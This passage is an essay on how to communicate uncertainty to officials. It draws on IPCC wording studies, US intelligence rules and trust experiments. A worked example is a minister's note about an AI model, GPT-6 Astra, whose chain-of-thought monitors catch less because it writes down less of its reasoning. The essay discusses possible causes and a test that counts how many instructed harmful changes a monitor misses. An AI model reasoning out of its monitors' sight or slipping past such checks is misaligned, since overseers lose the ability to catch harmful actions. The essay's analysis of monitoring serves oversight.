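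Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same problem in many languages in a larger study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which tested 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries. Budescu (2016), summarising the results in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that people in every sample read the statements as closer to 50% than their authors intended. A reader with this tendency will underestimate a danger that experts call very likely and overestimate one they call very unlikely.

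An easy partial remedy is to show the number beside the word each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In that study, people who saw both gave readings closer to the official meanings, and their readings varied less from person to person. According to an account from Fordham University, the share of correct readings doubled for the most extreme words.

Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. When he and his colleagues derived new ranges from American answers and applied them to answers from Britain and Australia, about 40% of readings fitted, compared with 26% under the IPCC's definitions. Most readings still did not fit, so the numbers would still be needed. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that researchers unanimously criticise the use of words alone.

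Official definitions also differ from each other. The table combines the American intelligence scale with three that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares.

| Organisation | "Likely" | Next step up |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| NATO | 60–90% | "Highly likely", more than 90% |

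An American intelligence analyst would call a probability of 85% "very likely", while the other three would call it only "likely". AI developers use even less precise phrases. When OpenAI wrote that it was "fairly confident" it had put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, one official could have read that as 70% and another as 95%. An official relying on that statement needs to know which figure OpenAI meant, because the chance that the statement is wrong is 30% on the first reading and 5% on the second.

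### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. For unemployment the estimate was 1,484,000 people. One group read only the estimate, another also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

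Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but the drop with the caveat was too large to be explained by chance. Trust in the report's writers did not fall with the range. It fell slightly with the caveat, but a second experiment did not reproduce this. Across all their studies, which included 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, the researchers found that giving uncertainty as numbers had only a minor effect on trust.

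In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19. Seeing a range may have slightly reduced people's trust in the number, but it did not affect their trust in the source. Averages can hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

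The verbal caveat in the experiments was much vaguer than the numerical range, so the results do not show that words are generally worse than numbers. Readers told that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" learn that it is uncertain, but not how uncertain. A precise sentence such as "the true figure is probably within 5% of this one" might have worked as well as the range.

Readers also need help judging a range. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues made the range half or twice as wide, and people found the number about equally uncertain each time. A minister who reads that a monitor misses between 5% and 40% of dangerous actions may therefore not see the problem unless told that the system would be acceptable at 5% but not at 40%.

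The participants in these experiments were volunteers and members of the public, and none of the experiments concerned AI. Officials and executives may interpret statements of uncertainty more accurately because they read more reports and can ask questions, or less accurately if they are short of time or already prefer one answer. The evidence from Challenger does concern people with authority, but it comes from one disaster and largely from what those people said afterwards.

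The experiments measured how people react to uncertainty about a number, but an unexplained shift in an AI system usually comes with a precise number and an unknown cause. A range cannot express "we do not know which training change did this". The results support giving numbers where they are available, but they do not show how best to describe uncertainty about the cause.

### Likelihood and confidence

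American intelligence agencies have worked on a closely related problem for decades, because their readers are officials who must act on incomplete evidence. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with adding percentages to its judgments, partly because of dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House.

The agencies' present rules are in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event or development is, and the directive gives seven terms for it, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is, which depends on the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analyst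 understands the subject.

Analysts are not allowed to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. This rule prevents statements such as "we have moderate confidence that the new reward probably caused the shift", which a reader could take to mean anything from an even chance to near certainty.

An unexplained shift needs both because the same probability can call for different decisions. Suppose that two analysts each put the chance that a new reward caused a shift at 60%. One has already run every useful experiment, and the results are mixed. The other has only compared dates, but could retrain a small model within two days, a test that would give the right answer 90% of the time. If the test pointed to the reward, the second analyst's 60% would become

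$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 93\%$$

If it pointed elsewhere, the probability would fall to about 14%. A decision maker who can wait two days should wait for the second analyst, but would gain nothing by waiting for the first. Someone who hears only "60%" cannot tell these situations apart.

A report may also need more than one confidence level. In November 2025, a phrase such as "we are fairly confident in our findings" would have hidden the difference between how much OpenAI knew about the rise of "goblin" and how much it knew about the cause.

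The directive does not define levels of confidence, and a paper from National Intelligence University reports that agencies have therefore used them inconsistently. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A confidence label needs a reason beside it, as in "low confidence, because we have compared dates but not retrained the model". Readers who disagree with the label can then still use the reason.

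ODNI also expects analysts to put the main message first, assess plausible alternative explanations, and say what new information would change their judgment. All three would have helped Thiokol's engineers and also suit a note about an AI model.

### A note to a minister about Astra

Suppose that on 7 September 2026, four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an adviser has to write to a minister. The tax agency wants to let Astra change the agency's computer systems without a person approving each change. A monitor will read Astra's reasoning and raise an alarm if anything looks wrong. The agency's plan and the adviser's judgments are imaginary, but the facts about Astra are real.

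A poor note might read:

> GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's best-behaved model so far, and serious misbehaviour has fallen by 53%. Monitorability has decreased. The cause is somewhat uncertain and OpenAI is investigating it, but is confident that the model's architecture is not responsible. We will keep the matter under review.

The minister would probably approve the plan without realising that its main safeguard works less well on this model. The 53% is a fall in flags, not in incidents, and OpenAI's confidence about the architecture did not extend to the whole fall in monitorability. In the experiments, vague caveats like "some uncertainty" lowered trust, and this one gives the minister no guidance on what to do.

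A better note would still fit on one page:

> We recommend letting Astra propose changes to the tax systems but requiring a person to approve each one, which will delay each change by about a day. We need your decision by Friday 11 September, because otherwise the agency will let Astra make changes alone from Monday. The agency's plan relies on a second AI model that reads Astra's reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors of this kind did worse with Astra than with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra. It is almost certain (95–99%) that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Our confidence in this is moderate: the result held on almost every set of tasks at medium effort, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and mainly used one monitor. It is likely (55–80%) that Astra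 misbehaves less often than Sol, but our confidence in this is low because part of the evidence comes from reading Astra's reasoning. We do not know how many harmful changes the agency's monitor would miss, because nobody has tested it on the tax systems. We see three possible reasons why Astra is harder to monitor, and more than one may be right. The first is greater ability. In British government tests, Astra solved much longer maths problems than Sol without written reasoning, though it may have seen some of them before. If this is the cause, later models will probably be hard to monitor too, and the agency will need other safeguards. The second is design. Astra uses some of its layers more than once for each word, which leaves room for more unwritten reasoning, but we have seen no test of how much this matters. If it is the cause, the agency could buy a model with a different design.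 The third is training. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not directly score the reasoning, but a reward for using less computation could still have shortened it. In that case, a retrained version might be easier to monitor. The safeguard is weaker today under all three explanations, so you need not wait until we know the cause. By 9 October the agency will instruct Astra to make 100 harmful changes in a copy of its systems and count how many the monitor reports. If the monitor reports all 100, we will recommend letting Astra make minor changes alone. Otherwise we will recommend keeping human approval.

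The test in the last paragraph gives the minister a date and a result to expect. It also has a statistical meaning. If the monitor really missed 3% of such changes, it would still report all 100 about 5% of the time, because

$$0.97^{100} \approx 4.8\%$$

A perfect result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the monitor misses fewer than 3% of changes like these. It would be weaker evidence about harm Astra did without being told to, because a model told to do damage may mention the instruction in its reasoning, which would make it easier to catch. For this reason, the offer in the note to relax the rule covers only minor changes.

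The adviser would have had to revise the explanation of the causes in November, when OpenAI's researchers published new findings about ability and architecture. But the study did not measure how many harmful changes a monitor would miss in a tax system, so the recommendation would have stayed the same and the minister would have lost nothing by deciding in September.

The adviser can test such a note without running an experiment. They can give a draft to two or three colleagues who know nothing about Astra and ask what they would decide, how likely they think it is that the monitor has become weaker, and what they would expect to hear by 9 October. If the answers differ widely, it is also hard to predict how the minister will read the note.

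### Doubt as an excuse

Everyone can use a note like this as a reason to do nothing. The minister can wait until the cause is known, and the developer can point to three possible causes and accept responsibility for none. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC used scientific uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said it warned late because it wanted to learn more.

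However, doubt can also lead people to go ahead. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers treated inconclusive data as a reason to proceed, because the countdown would continue unless someone stopped it. People in doubt tend to accept whatever will happen if nobody decides. The writer of a good note therefore has to state that default, as the adviser does by warning that Astra will start making changes alone on Monday.

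The adviser might get a quicker decision by leaving out the alternatives and writing that Astra's design has made it unsafe to monitor. But if OpenAI then showed that the design made little difference, the minister might drop the human approval as well, even though the reason for it remained. The minister would also take the adviser's next warning less seriously.

An analyst who admits uncertainty still has to reach a conclusion. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. An adviser who only listed three possible causes would have avoided the hardest part of the job, which was to notice that all three led to the same advice.

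The objection applies more strongly to developers, because they decide which experiments to run. A company that never retrains a model without the suspect reward can truthfully say for years that it does not know whether the reward was responsible. A note can make this position harder to maintain by recording which test would settle the question, who could run it and whether they have agreed to. A decision maker can then keep a restriction in place until the results arrive, which gives the developer a reason to run the test. NASA's usual rule similarly required a contractor to show that its rocket was ready.

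That rule would be far too strict if it applied to every unexplained shift. It could have delayed a ChatGPT release over a few extra mentions of goblins. It makes more sense when the shift weakens a safeguard or the harm would be hard to undo. Delaying each change to a country's tax systems by a day is reasonable while the agency finds out what its monitor misses.
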